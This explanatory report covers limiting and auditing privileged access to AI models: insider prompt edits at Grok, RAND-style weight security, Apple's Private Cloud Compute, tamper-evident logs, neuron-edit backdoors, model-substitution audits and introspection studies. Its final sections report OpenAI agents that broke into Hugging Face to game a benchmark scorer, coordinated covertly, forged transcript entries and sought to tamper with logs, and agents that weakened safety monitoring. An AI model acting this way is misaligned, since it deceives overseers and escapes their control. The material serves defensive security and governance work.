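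The developer can therefore approve the request, giving named members of her team read-only access to a few agreed layers. The 20 days should start when her first test runs successfully, because a week spent waiting for accounts and fixing the connection would otherwise leave her only 15 working days. Her access should end automatically, and the developer should then delete the saved activations but let her keep her results. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box work to take longer than 20 days, so the two sides should agree in advance on what would justify an extension.

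If an evaluator needs to examine the raw activations in ways the interface doesn't allow, the developer can invite her to work on-site. The developer should refuse access until it can provide a copy of the model without customer traffic. If she finds signs that the model recognises her tests, she will have a good reason to ask for steering access as well.

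## Limiting what staff, operators and AI agents can do

Many of a developer's employees have access to a model's internals by default, while outside evaluators have to ask for it. Researchers change the weights in training, engineers read activations to find bugs, and administrators can often log in to the machines that hold the model. Staff at a cloud company may be able to do the same on machines the company rents out. None of these people has to break in, so a firewall won't stop a careless or dishonest insider, or an intruder using an insider's stolen password.

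### Unauthorised changes to Grok

In 2025, xAI twice blamed unauthorised internal changes for the behaviour of its chatbot Grok. In February, users noticed a new line in the system prompt that precedes every conversation with Grok. The line told Grok to ignore sources that say Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company removed the line once users pointed it out. Babuschkin also said code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek.

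He took the episode as evidence that publishing the prompts worked. Users caught the line, but only after it had gone live, and a similar incident followed within three months.

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service. Nearly two days later, xAI said that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, broke internal policy and circumvented the code review process (Newsday, 2025).

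xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. VentureBeat quotes the third, a team working around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems miss.

Both accounts come from the company, which had an interest in blaming an individual. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tried Grok during the May incident and concluded from its nearly identical answers that someone had hard-coded the response. Her test supports the claim of a deliberate instruction, but it can't show who wrote it or who knew about it.

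According to xAI, the employees changed a prompt and did not touch Grok's activations or weights, so these are not cases of steering. They matter here because one person could change a model's answers for all its users. A prompt edit is also the easiest such change to notice. In February, users could read the offending sentence, but a steering vector with the same effect would have been a list of numbers.

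The first remedy, publishing system prompts, soon proved incomplete. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed a software update that had brought old instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that a line xAI blamed for the replies did not appear in the history of its published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live, because readers can't review a change that the company forgets to post.

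### RAND's recommendations

Much of what developers now do to protect models from their own staff follows *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and their co-authors, published by the American research institute RAND. The report describes 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of security. A company at level 3 should be able to stop criminal gangs and insiders, and one at level 4 should be able to withstand most operations by the world's leading state hackers.

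The RAND researchers recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. They also recommended hardening the interfaces through which everyone else uses the model, and running the model on hardware that protects the weights during use. Weight security has since become standard in company policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it as a component shared by twelve companies' policies, including those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon.

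A developer can apply these ideas by restricting people, restricting the interface they use, or removing the interface.

### Restricting people

Under least privilege, an engineer who measures a server's speed gets its timing data but no access to the weights. For more dangerous actions, two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before the system carries out a request. Break-glass access lets staff bypass this approval in an emergency, when waiting could prolong an outage.

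Anthropic's public record of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes plans from October 2024 that show how the first two rules can work together. Nobody would have permanent, high-privilege access to the weights. An employee who needed access would give a reason, confirm her identity with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. She would then receive temporary access with only the permissions she needed. Anthropic would also require review of all production code, since an employee without access to the weights could otherwise write a program that copied them for her. The company called the plans non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

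By May 2025, Anthropic was using two-party authorisation, which its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists alongside formal procedures for changes and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. If somebody abuses an approval, the transfer limits give the company more time to notice. Copying a 140-gigabyte model would take about 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, but about 13 days with outgoing traffic capped at one megabit per second.

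Approval failed in two different ways in the Grok cases. In February, reviewers missed the change, and in May, someone bypassed them. A company can prevent the second failure by making its deployment software block any change without a recorded approval. The first is harder to prevent, particularly for changes to a model's internals. A reviewer can object to a sentence she reads in a prompt, but she can't judge a steering vector or an adapter by looking at the file. She needs safety test results from before and after the change, as Xiong and colleagues recommended for steering.

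Break-glass access is the weakest part of this design. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, its 2024 announcement of a server system for AI requests, explains why. In a serious outage, administrators usually open a remote shell, which lets them type commands on the server. A company can control who opens the shell, but Apple considers it exceptionally difficult to limit what an administrator does once inside. She might accidentally copy users' data while backing up a failing machine. Ransomware gangs also try to steal administrators' credentials to gain the same freedom.

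### Restricting the interface

Staff can do a lot of work on a model without direct access to its weights. Anthropic's 2024 plans included research tools that would let staff work this way. Tinker, the fine-tuning platform from Thinking Machines Lab, is a tool of this kind that can do a lot with a few functions.

InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* describes two of them. A researcher writes a training program in Python on her own computer. When the program calls `forward_backward`, Thinking Machines' servers run a batch of her examples through the model and compute the loss and the gradients needed to improve it. When it calls `sample`, the servers generate text from the model so she can see how it now behaves. She chooses the examples and decides how to score the answers, while the platform assigns processors and keeps track of saved versions. The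 platform trains LoRA adapters, so many researchers can share the same base model.

These functions are low-level enough to support several kinds of training. Thinking Machines Lab published recipes for reinforcement learning and for training on people's preferences, and early users at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and Redwood Research applied Tinker to theorem proving, chemistry and groups of interacting models.

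A developer could put an interface like Tinker's in front of a closed model, so that staff could work with the model without being given the weights. The server could check an employee's permissions on each call and limit the number of calls. Tinker itself was not designed to keep a model secret. Its base models have open weights, and its main attraction is that customers don't have to manage a cluster of processors.

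This would protect the weights from theft better than it would protect the model from tampering. Anyone who can call `forward_backward` on harmful examples can train away a model's refusals, just as a fine-tuning customer can. A developer should therefore separate the permissions. Many employees could have access to `sample`, fewer could train experimental copies, and releasing a newly trained model to the public should require two people.

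The developer also has to limit what each function returns, since even log-probabilities can reveal part of a model. Somebody still runs the servers behind the interface, so this design reduces the number of people with full access, but not to zero.

### Removing the interface

Apple tried to eliminate privileged access to the servers of Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that are too demanding for an Apple device's own model. It wanted nobody except the user to be able to see a request, not even its own administrators during an outage. Apple left the remote shell and debugging tools out of the servers' software. Nobody can switch a server into developer mode or load additional software while it is running. The servers also have no general-purpose logging, and can send out only measurements and log entries whose format Apple specified and audited in advance.

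Apple could still install different software, so the design includes a public log of every release:

1. Apple records a cryptographic fingerprint of the software in a log that it can add to but can't alter without detection.
2. Each server produces a signed report of the software it is running.
3. Before sending a request, the user's device compares this report with the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers with a matching release can read it.

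Apple also promised to publish the software within 90 days of adding it to the log, so that researchers could inspect it. An employee who altered the software to read users' requests would have to get the altered version signed and leave a public record of it. xAI published its prompts but had no similar mechanism linking them to the version in use.

Other measures make it hard to target a particular user. An outside company relays the requests and hides the user's IP address, and only some of the servers can read any given request. An insider who broke into one server would get a small share of the traffic and could not direct a particular person's requests to it.

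The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the design from Apple's announcement, before any code was available. Its review, *PCC*, calls the design excellent on conventional security but raises several problems. Apple effectively owns the keys behind the servers' signed reports, so users still have to trust Apple. Graphics processors can leak data between programs, and Apple's M2 chips were still vulnerable to LeftoverLocals, a flaw that lets an attacker on the same machine read a language model's output. Hiding which server a user will reach makes that attack harder. Apple would also break its promise to keep no data if it ever used the system for training, because models retain some of their training data.

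Trail of Bits' remaining criticism is about the missing logs. It thinks Apple may have given up some reliability by restricting what its engineers can monitor. Apple might also fail to notice drift, in which users' requests gradually become less like the training data and the model's answers get worse.

Apple has since dealt with some of this. With *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, it released source code for several important components, including the program that filters the logs. It also offered up to $1 million for the most serious vulnerabilities, and $100,000 to anyone who could run software that the servers' reports did not cover. Outsiders can therefore check much more than Trail of Bits could, but their ability to inspect the log filter doesn't help Apple detect drift.

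In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the ban on privileged access still applies there, and Apple keeps complete control of the software. For components that could leak users' data, the signed reports now depend on keys from at least two independent suppliers. This partly addresses the complaint about Apple's keys, but devices still trust only software that Apple has approved.

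The expansion also brings in another company's buildings and staff. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, report that Google and Apple built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect that layer too. Apple said the version on Google's servers would move gradually towards the full set of protections during a summer preview, and did not claim full protection at launch.

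### What each design costs

People who repair servers and people who study models need much of the access that these designs take away:

| Design | What a dishonest insider can still do | Cost to interpretability research | Cost to outage repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict people | Misuse access after approval, or get a careless colleague to approve | Delays, but any experiment remains possible | Delays, unless engineers use break-glass access |
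| Restrict the interface | Train or query the model harmfully; administrators keep full access | Only experiments that the interface supports | Little, because administrators keep their tools |
| Remove the interface | Try to get altered software through a public release | No work on live requests | Engineers have only the measurements chosen in advance |

When a company removes the interface for reading and changing activations, interpretability researchers lose the most, because their work depends on it. They can do much of this work on a separate copy of the model with artificial prompts. Apple similarly lets outsiders run a version of its server software on a Mac, where they can modify and debug it with demonstration models.

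Some questions can't be answered on a copy, however. For instance, Anthropic's comparison of how often Claude suspects it is being tested included real conversations. On a service that worked like Private Cloud Compute, the developer could do that research only with volunteers who agreed to let researchers read the model's activations from their conversations, and volunteers may not behave like other users.

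A restricted interface is less severe, but its designers have to anticipate what researchers will want. The functions `forward_backward` and `sample` are enough to train a model and see its answers, but not to record a chosen layer's activations or add a steering vector. An interpretability team would need extra functions for that, and each one would give an insider another way to read or change the model.

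Engineers can't know in advance which measurements they will need to repair an outage. With a remote shell, an engineer can run new checks as she learns more about the fault. On Apple's servers, if the approved measurements don't show the cause, she has to add a new one, get it through review and release new software. Restarting a server may also remove evidence, because the design makes stored data unreadable after each restart. It's hard to judge from outside how much these limits reduce the reliability of Apple's servers.

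No developer could use the third design for everything, because training a model means changing it. A reasonable compromise would be to use different designs for different copies of the model. The service that handles customers' requests could run without a shell or debugging tools. Researchers could work through a broad interface on copies that never receive customer data. Two people would have to approve the few remaining tasks that involve handling the weights directly or releasing a new model.

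### What NIST and the laboratories require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets rules for privileged users in Special Publication 800-171, which it wrote for organisations that hold sensitive government information. Revision 3 requires these organisations to give users only the access they need for their assigned tasks, and to review that access periodically. They must limit privileged accounts to specified people or roles, and people with those accounts must use non-privileged accounts for ordinary work. The system must also log the use of privileged functions.

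xAI (2026) bases its information security on this revision. Its framework from June 2026 names insiders among the threats it plans for, and lists access based on an employee's role, encryption of the weights and real-time monitoring against unauthorised transfers. But 800-171 is about keeping information confidential, and the Grok incidents involved no leak. xAI's framework also counts system prompts among its safeguards, alongside safety training and filters. By that description, an employee who can edit the prompt can weaken a safeguard, and her access needs the same care as access to the weights.

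OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and EU rules, lists separate controls for model weights and the interfaces to them. The controls for the weights of unreleased models include encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person and detailed logging. Only authorised staff may use an interface to the model's parameters, and OpenAI limits the rate of use and regularly reviews who has access. OpenAI also screens employees and contractors and watches for unusual activity.

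Anthropic changed its position on insiders on 14 May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. ASL-3 is the set of protections it activated later that month with Claude Opus 4. Two-party authorisation can still stop a careless employee or an opportunistic thief, but Anthropic did not promise that the standard as a whole would stop a skilled insider.

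Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) is more ambitious. It makes recommendations for the whole industry that apply once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. It recommends that even malicious employees with the most access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. A developer would probably need controls on everyone, including its chief executive and most privileged engineers, and these would have to cover unauthorised changes to models. The policy also suggests protecting the weights at roughly RAND's security level 4. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unless its competitors do the same.

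All of these documents are the companies' own descriptions of their controls. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside checks mostly cover particular models or security certification, and that there is little evidence they cover a developer's organisational controls as a whole. A company's promise to require multi-party approval is therefore weaker evidence than a test in which someone tries to act without that approval.

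### AI agents as account holders

An AI agent that writes code or runs experiments needs accounts and passwords like any employee. NIST's rule already covers such agents in principle, since it applies to processes acting on behalf of users as well as to users. Anthropic's policy explicitly treats AI systems as insiders. The company plans to collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems. According to OpenAI's framework, models run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with restricted outgoing connections by default.

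In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. An agent can do this simply by misunderstanding its instructions, so telling it to leave the monitoring alone is not enough. The agent's account must lack permission to change the monitoring, so that the system blocks any attempt.

A developer can decide what to allow by starting from the task. These examples are a judgement, since none of the published policies goes into this much detail:

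| Task | What the agent needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a fault in the model server | To read the code, propose a change and test it on a small open model | Approving its own change; passwords for the live service; the weights |
| Diagnose an outage | To read measurements and error logs | A remote shell; a human can run the commands it suggests |
| Study a model's activations | To read and steer a separate copy with artificial prompts | Customers' requests; steering settings on the live model |
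| Train an experimental model | `forward_backward` and `sample`, within a fixed budget | Downloading the weights; putting the model into service |

None of these tasks requires permission to change the systems that monitor the agent. An agent assigned to improve the monitoring software can propose changes for a person outside its control to test and install.

Agents often receive far more access than their tasks require because employees start them from their own accounts. An agent started this way can do anything the employee can, including things she has forgotten she is allowed to do. Each agent should have a separate account that expires when the task ends, and any agents it starts should get no more access than it has.

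Two-person approval should require at least one human, because if one copy of a model requests access and another approves it, both may make the same mistake. But an agent may ask for approval hundreds of times a day, and a person who has to answer every request will soon stop reading them. It is safer to let the agent work freely in a sandbox and require human approval only before something leaves the sandbox, such as a code change, a file or a newly trained model.

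## Logging, checking and investigating privileged access

Checking and investigating privileged access depends on logging that somebody set up in advance. A developer who approves a steering session needs the logs to find out later what the user did in it, and an operator who discovers that a debugging endpoint has been open for months needs them to find out who called it.

### What to record

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators of AI incidents lack what they call model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a model's behaviour and the exact version, configuration and serving context that produced it. An ordinary access log might show that an engineer's account reached a server at 10:14, but not which steering vector was active. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and sets rules for keeping those logs, but it doesn't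 define this kind of link.

Whatever the channel, a record should identify the user, the time, the purpose, the approver and the model version. If the user is an AI agent, the record should also name the person responsible for it. The remaining fields depend on what the channel can do:

| Channel | What the record should identify | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Number of tokens scored; any logit bias | Number of values returned |
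| Activations | Layers and token positions; source of the prompts | Size, location and deletion date of saved files |
| Steering | Vector, layer and strength; prompts | Answers; whether the vector is off again |
| Fine-tuning | Base model; dataset; settings; any auditing agent's risk score | Name and hash of the new model or adapter |
| Debugging endpoint | Address; settings before the call | Reply; settings after the call |
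| Weight files | Hash of the file; destination | Amount of data copied |

Here is an invented record of a complete steering session. The user is an outside evaluator who has found signs that a model recognises her tests and wants to see how it behaves when it doesn't recognise them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | 20418; hash of the previous record `7c1e…a0` |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 09:02 to 11:47 UTC; access expires at 17:00 |
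| User | Evaluator E-31, signed in with a hardware key; no AI agent |
| Purpose | Test behaviour with the model's awareness of testing suppressed |
| Approval | Request 882; model owner and security officer, 27 November |
| Permitted range | Layer 40; strengths from −4 to 4; artificial prompts only |
| Model | Separate copy of release 3.2; weights `b94d…17`; no adapters; server build 5512 |
| Settings | System prompt `03af…c8`; always pick the top-scoring token |
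| Vectors | "Test awareness" `e61b…52`, built by E-31 from prompt set `4d90…3e`; random vector `88c2…f1` of equal length |
| Use | Every token position; test-awareness vector at 0, −2 and −4; random vector at 4 |
| Input | 500 artificial prompts, set `a57f…09` |
| Output | 2,000 answers, kept on the server as `d3e8…6b`; 2,000 scores (16 kilobytes) downloaded |
| Refused requests | One, at strength −6, at 10:31 |
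| Close | Vectors removed; 20 check prompts give the same answers as before the session |

With this record and the stored files, another engineer could run the session again. She could also see that the evaluator once asked for more than the approval allowed. One such request is probably a typing mistake, but a long run of them would justify a phone call.

### Keeping records private and intact

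Logging everything would create a new privacy risk, because stored activations can expose users' prompts and, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, their personal traits. Operators seldom need to keep activations for an investigation, since anyone with the weights, the text and any steering vector used can recompute them almost exactly by running the text through the model again.

Prompt text is harder to do without. An operator can store a hash of each prompt and use it later to confirm that a user sent a particular text. She should mix in a secret key, because otherwise anyone with the log could hash a list of likely prompts and look for matches. But an investigator can't work out from a hash what an unknown prompt contained.

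A reasonable compromise is to log privileged sessions in full and ordinary traffic sparingly. Full records of sessions that use only artificial prompts expose no customer data. For ordinary traffic, the operator could keep times, accounts and model versions for a long period, but encrypt the text, delete it sooner and require two people to open it. An engineer repairing the live service is the difficult case, but the log can list which requests she opened without copying their contents.

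People shouldn't be able to edit the records of their own work, since anyone who misuses access has an obvious reason to delete the evidence. The server that carries out an action should therefore write the record and immediately send it to a system that the server's own administrators can't change. Each record $r_n$ can also include the hash of the one before it:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, r_n)$$

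Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins the two pieces of data. If someone alters record 50, its hash changes and so does every later one. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so the operator should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider or publish it, as Apple does with the log of its server software.

An incident in July 2026 tested the value of separate logs. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while working on a security benchmark. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), at least 20% of the agents in its data showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, because they believed an automated scorer would read them. Some could edit the logs inside their own containers, the isolated environments they ran in, but OpenAI kept the real transcripts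 elsewhere. METR found no agent that changed those after the fact, though it couldn't rule this out.

The agents falsified new entries by taking over part of the software that carried out their commands, so a transcript could show one command while a different one ran. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always as small, obvious tests. Because a log of what an agent requested can be falsified this way, the machine that performs the action also needs to keep its own record.

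### Why approved weights need checking

In *Lazare, veni foras*, published in November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft planted backdoors in open models by editing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units in a feed-forward layer, without retraining. When a trigger appears in its input, an edited model working as an agent issues a command the attacker chose. An insider could therefore take control of a model by changing very little of it.

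On a model with 8 billion parameters, the backdoor worked in at least 98.8% of the triggered tests and never activated in the harmless ones. On a 27-billion-parameter model, it worked only 51% to 84% of the time, but the altered model still scored close to the original on standard benchmarks. An attacker needs permission to change the weights, which an employee might have. Pogorelec (2026) lists compromised accounts, development pipelines and storage systems as other possible routes in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. He also reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

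AI agents can find such edits by examining the weights. Without a clean copy for comparison, a detector built by an agent flagged 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 models on a sharing site had backdoors of this type, the detector would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about 96 clean ones.

Microsoft had announced a different scanner in February, in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). AI News reports that it caught 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. The scanner looks for traces that a model has memorised its poisoned training data, and an edit made without such training might not leave them.

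Comparing a model's weights with those of the original is a more reliable way to detect these backdoors, because they change a few groups of weights a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. Microsoft's security team recommends this comparison before deployment and after every update.

Once a developer has approved a file, it can hash the file, sign the hash and have its servers refuse to load anything else. In practice, this check detects any change to the file after signing. But the signature shows only that somebody approved the file, so if an insider added a backdoor before approval, the signed file will contain it. The check also doesn't cover changes to the weights in memory after loading, which vLLM's `/update_weights` endpoint is designed to make.

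### Checking the answers

A customer can't hash the weights on a provider's server, so she has to judge the model from its answers. A dishonest provider could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this that needs only the text of 200 answers and a copy of the advertised model. Her copy scores each answer by how surprising it finds the wording:

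$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

For each token $t$, $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gives that token. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the expected mean and variance of $s_t$ at that point. An answer that the advertised model wrote should usually score near zero.

Honest providers also choose different settings, which can shift every answer's score. The test allows for this by adjusting the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, until the scores balance around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the provider if there are too many.

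On 26 services that the researchers classed as honest, the test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. Its success at catching substitutes depended heavily on the substitute. These figures are for typical user settings:

| Advertised model | Substitute | Caught when it answers 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
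| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same older model on two services, so a customer can't assume that a test that detected a substitute once will detect it again. But an audit costs less than $0.16 in fees, and doubling the number of requests improved detection in several of the weaker cases.

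In *API-TAIL*'s main comparison, two earlier tests caught none of the 10% substitutions. One came from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which had reported better detection than rival tests in its own experiments. *API-TAIL* adapted both tests and required them to tolerate a wide range of honest settings, which makes substitutes harder to catch. A stricter test can flag honest providers by mistake. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a new system prompt or different decoding settings can make an honest provider look dishonest.

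### Recomputing a sample

A provider or auditor who knows the exact settings can recompute answers on a trusted copy of the model and look for differences. This is difficult because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which varies with the hardware and with the other requests in a batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the top-scoring token.

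Their method tolerates small differences. When a server picks tokens at random, it adds random noise to the logits and takes the highest total. The auditor uses the same random seed, so her trusted copy adds identical noise. She gives the trusted copy the answer so far and measures how far the server's next token, $t^*$, falls short of the one the copy would pick, $\hat{t}$:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

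Here $\ell$ is a token's logit, $g$ is its noise and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the copy's totals are 7.30 for "river", 7.28 for "stream" and 4.10 for "bank". If the server picked "stream", $\delta$ is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it picked "bank", $\delta$ is 3.20, and the auditor should suspect that something else has changed.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest use. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a normal model from one with 4-bit quantization (AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Quantization saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. The method did worse when the auditor and provider used different processors. For one model, the differences between processors made it hard to detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

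A second version compares compressed activations and needs only two tokens to detect the same quantization. But it can't show that the model wrote the text, because a dishonest provider could run any text through the right model and submit the resulting activations. Cryptographic proofs would require less trust, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from Llama-2-7B.

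No single check catches every change:

| Change | Signed weights | Statistical comparison | Recomputed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different weight file on the server | Caught | Usually caught | Caught |
| Backdoor added before approval | Missed | Missed if the reference copy has it too | Missed if the trusted copy has it too |
| Backdoor added after approval | Caught in the file, missed in memory | Missed unless a test prompt contains the trigger | Missed unless the sample contains the trigger |
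| Steering vector or adapter on all traffic | Missed unless the server checks these too | May pass as an honest difference in settings | Probably caught |
| Cheaper model for 10% of requests | Missed | 0% to 100% of audits, depending on the substitute | Caught if the sample includes enough of those requests |

The entries for steering and backdoors are inferences from how the checks work. Recomputation covers the most cases, but it requires the operator to keep the text of some live requests, which brings back the privacy problem. If she recomputes only her own test prompts, an insider who can recognise them could leave those answers untouched.

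### Whether a model can notice the change itself

A model that could tell when someone had altered its activations would provide another kind of alarm. Researchers call this ability introspection, and it is separate from a person's permission to read activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the best-known results, first reported in 2025. Lindsey added a vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

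Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, noticing the injection and naming the concept about 20% of the time. There were no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In some successful trials, the model reported the injection before the concept had affected its writing, so it couldn't have worked this out from its own text. When asked more openly whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 succeeded 42% of the time. The effect vanished when Lindsey injected the concept at too early or too late a layer. He calls the ability highly unreliable.

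Open models have given mixed results. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied any injection, although its activations contained clear signs of one. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

Other researchers doubt that such answers are introspection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested small models with questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injections could make the models more likely to say "yes" in general, so a "yes" about an injected thought was weak evidence that the model had detected it. A vector for bread also makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model biased towards "yes" might still name the right concept without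 introspecting. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another explanation, in which a steered model detects only that the text in its context looks unusual.

In *LLM Introspection*, his 4 December review of a year of this work, Shiller (2026) repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. He considers the question open because outsiders can't directly test the leading companies' own models, which are the most likely candidates for introspection.

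A security engineer doesn't need to settle it either, because an alarm based on unusual text would still be useful if it worked. The error rates are the bigger obstacle. An alarm that misses four injections in five is a weak defence, and no false alarms in 100 trials is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a service running a million checks a day could face 30,000 false alarms.

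An alarm that relies on the model's own reports also depends on the model that the attacker is altering. An attacker might be able to suppress a report of an injection by pushing the model towards "no", if pushing it towards "yes" can produce one. The main experiments injected recognisable concepts, but an attacker could pick a vector that the model fails to report. Newer models may do better than Opus 4.1, but an operator can already detect an unauthorised vector more directly by having the server list every vector it applies.

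### Investigating after an incident

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show how access limits what an investigator can conclude. A financial firm's AI assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's developer has white-box access and can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has grey-box access to logs and prompts, which is enough to rule out some other causes but not to examine the model. A regulator with black-box access sees only the model's answers, then learns that the developer has already updated the model, so the regulator's conclusions deserve the least confidence.

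Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to collect the evidence that disappears fastest first. Activations disappear first, followed by the full prompt that the model received and any network traffic in progress. Logs last longer, and weights and training data last longest. The short-lived evidence usually exists only if someone set up recording beforehand. The developer usually keeps the durable evidence, which often explains the most. They haven't yet tested their procedure on a set of real investigations.

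METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach ran into several of these limits. OpenAI had been running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether they can exploit known software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents began looking for ways to cheat the scorer. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model OpenAI calls HPIM. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype that was not intended for release.

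Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. This was unusually generous grey-box access, in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's terms.

The investigators could not query HPIM. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to research, including by its own staff. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented some of the most informative experiments. Investigators could have replayed a transcript with one message removed to see whether the agent still joined the attack, or recomputed its activations at the moment it decided to join. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found no mention of activations or interpretability in either METR's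 report or OpenAI's. A developer could keep such experiments possible by letting investigators run a sealed copy of the model on an isolated machine, with no tools or network connection.

The logs had gaps too. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, and added a much broader set on METR's third visit. METR then traced 100 random messages back to their senders and estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts didn't show when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out.

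Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The reading agents made errors, such as describing one agent's deception without making clear that it was malicious, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it on purpose. Having another company's model read the transcripts as well would have reduced that risk, but OpenAI would have had to let its transcripts leave the company.

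METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the inquiry. Six closely resembled ones METR had already published, and OpenAI requested the seventh. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says no redaction affected its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how the behaviour arose in training, so its evidence is much stronger on what the agents did than on why the model was inclined to do it. Henry quotes OpenAI's finding that its current system for monitoring chains of thought, if it had been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.
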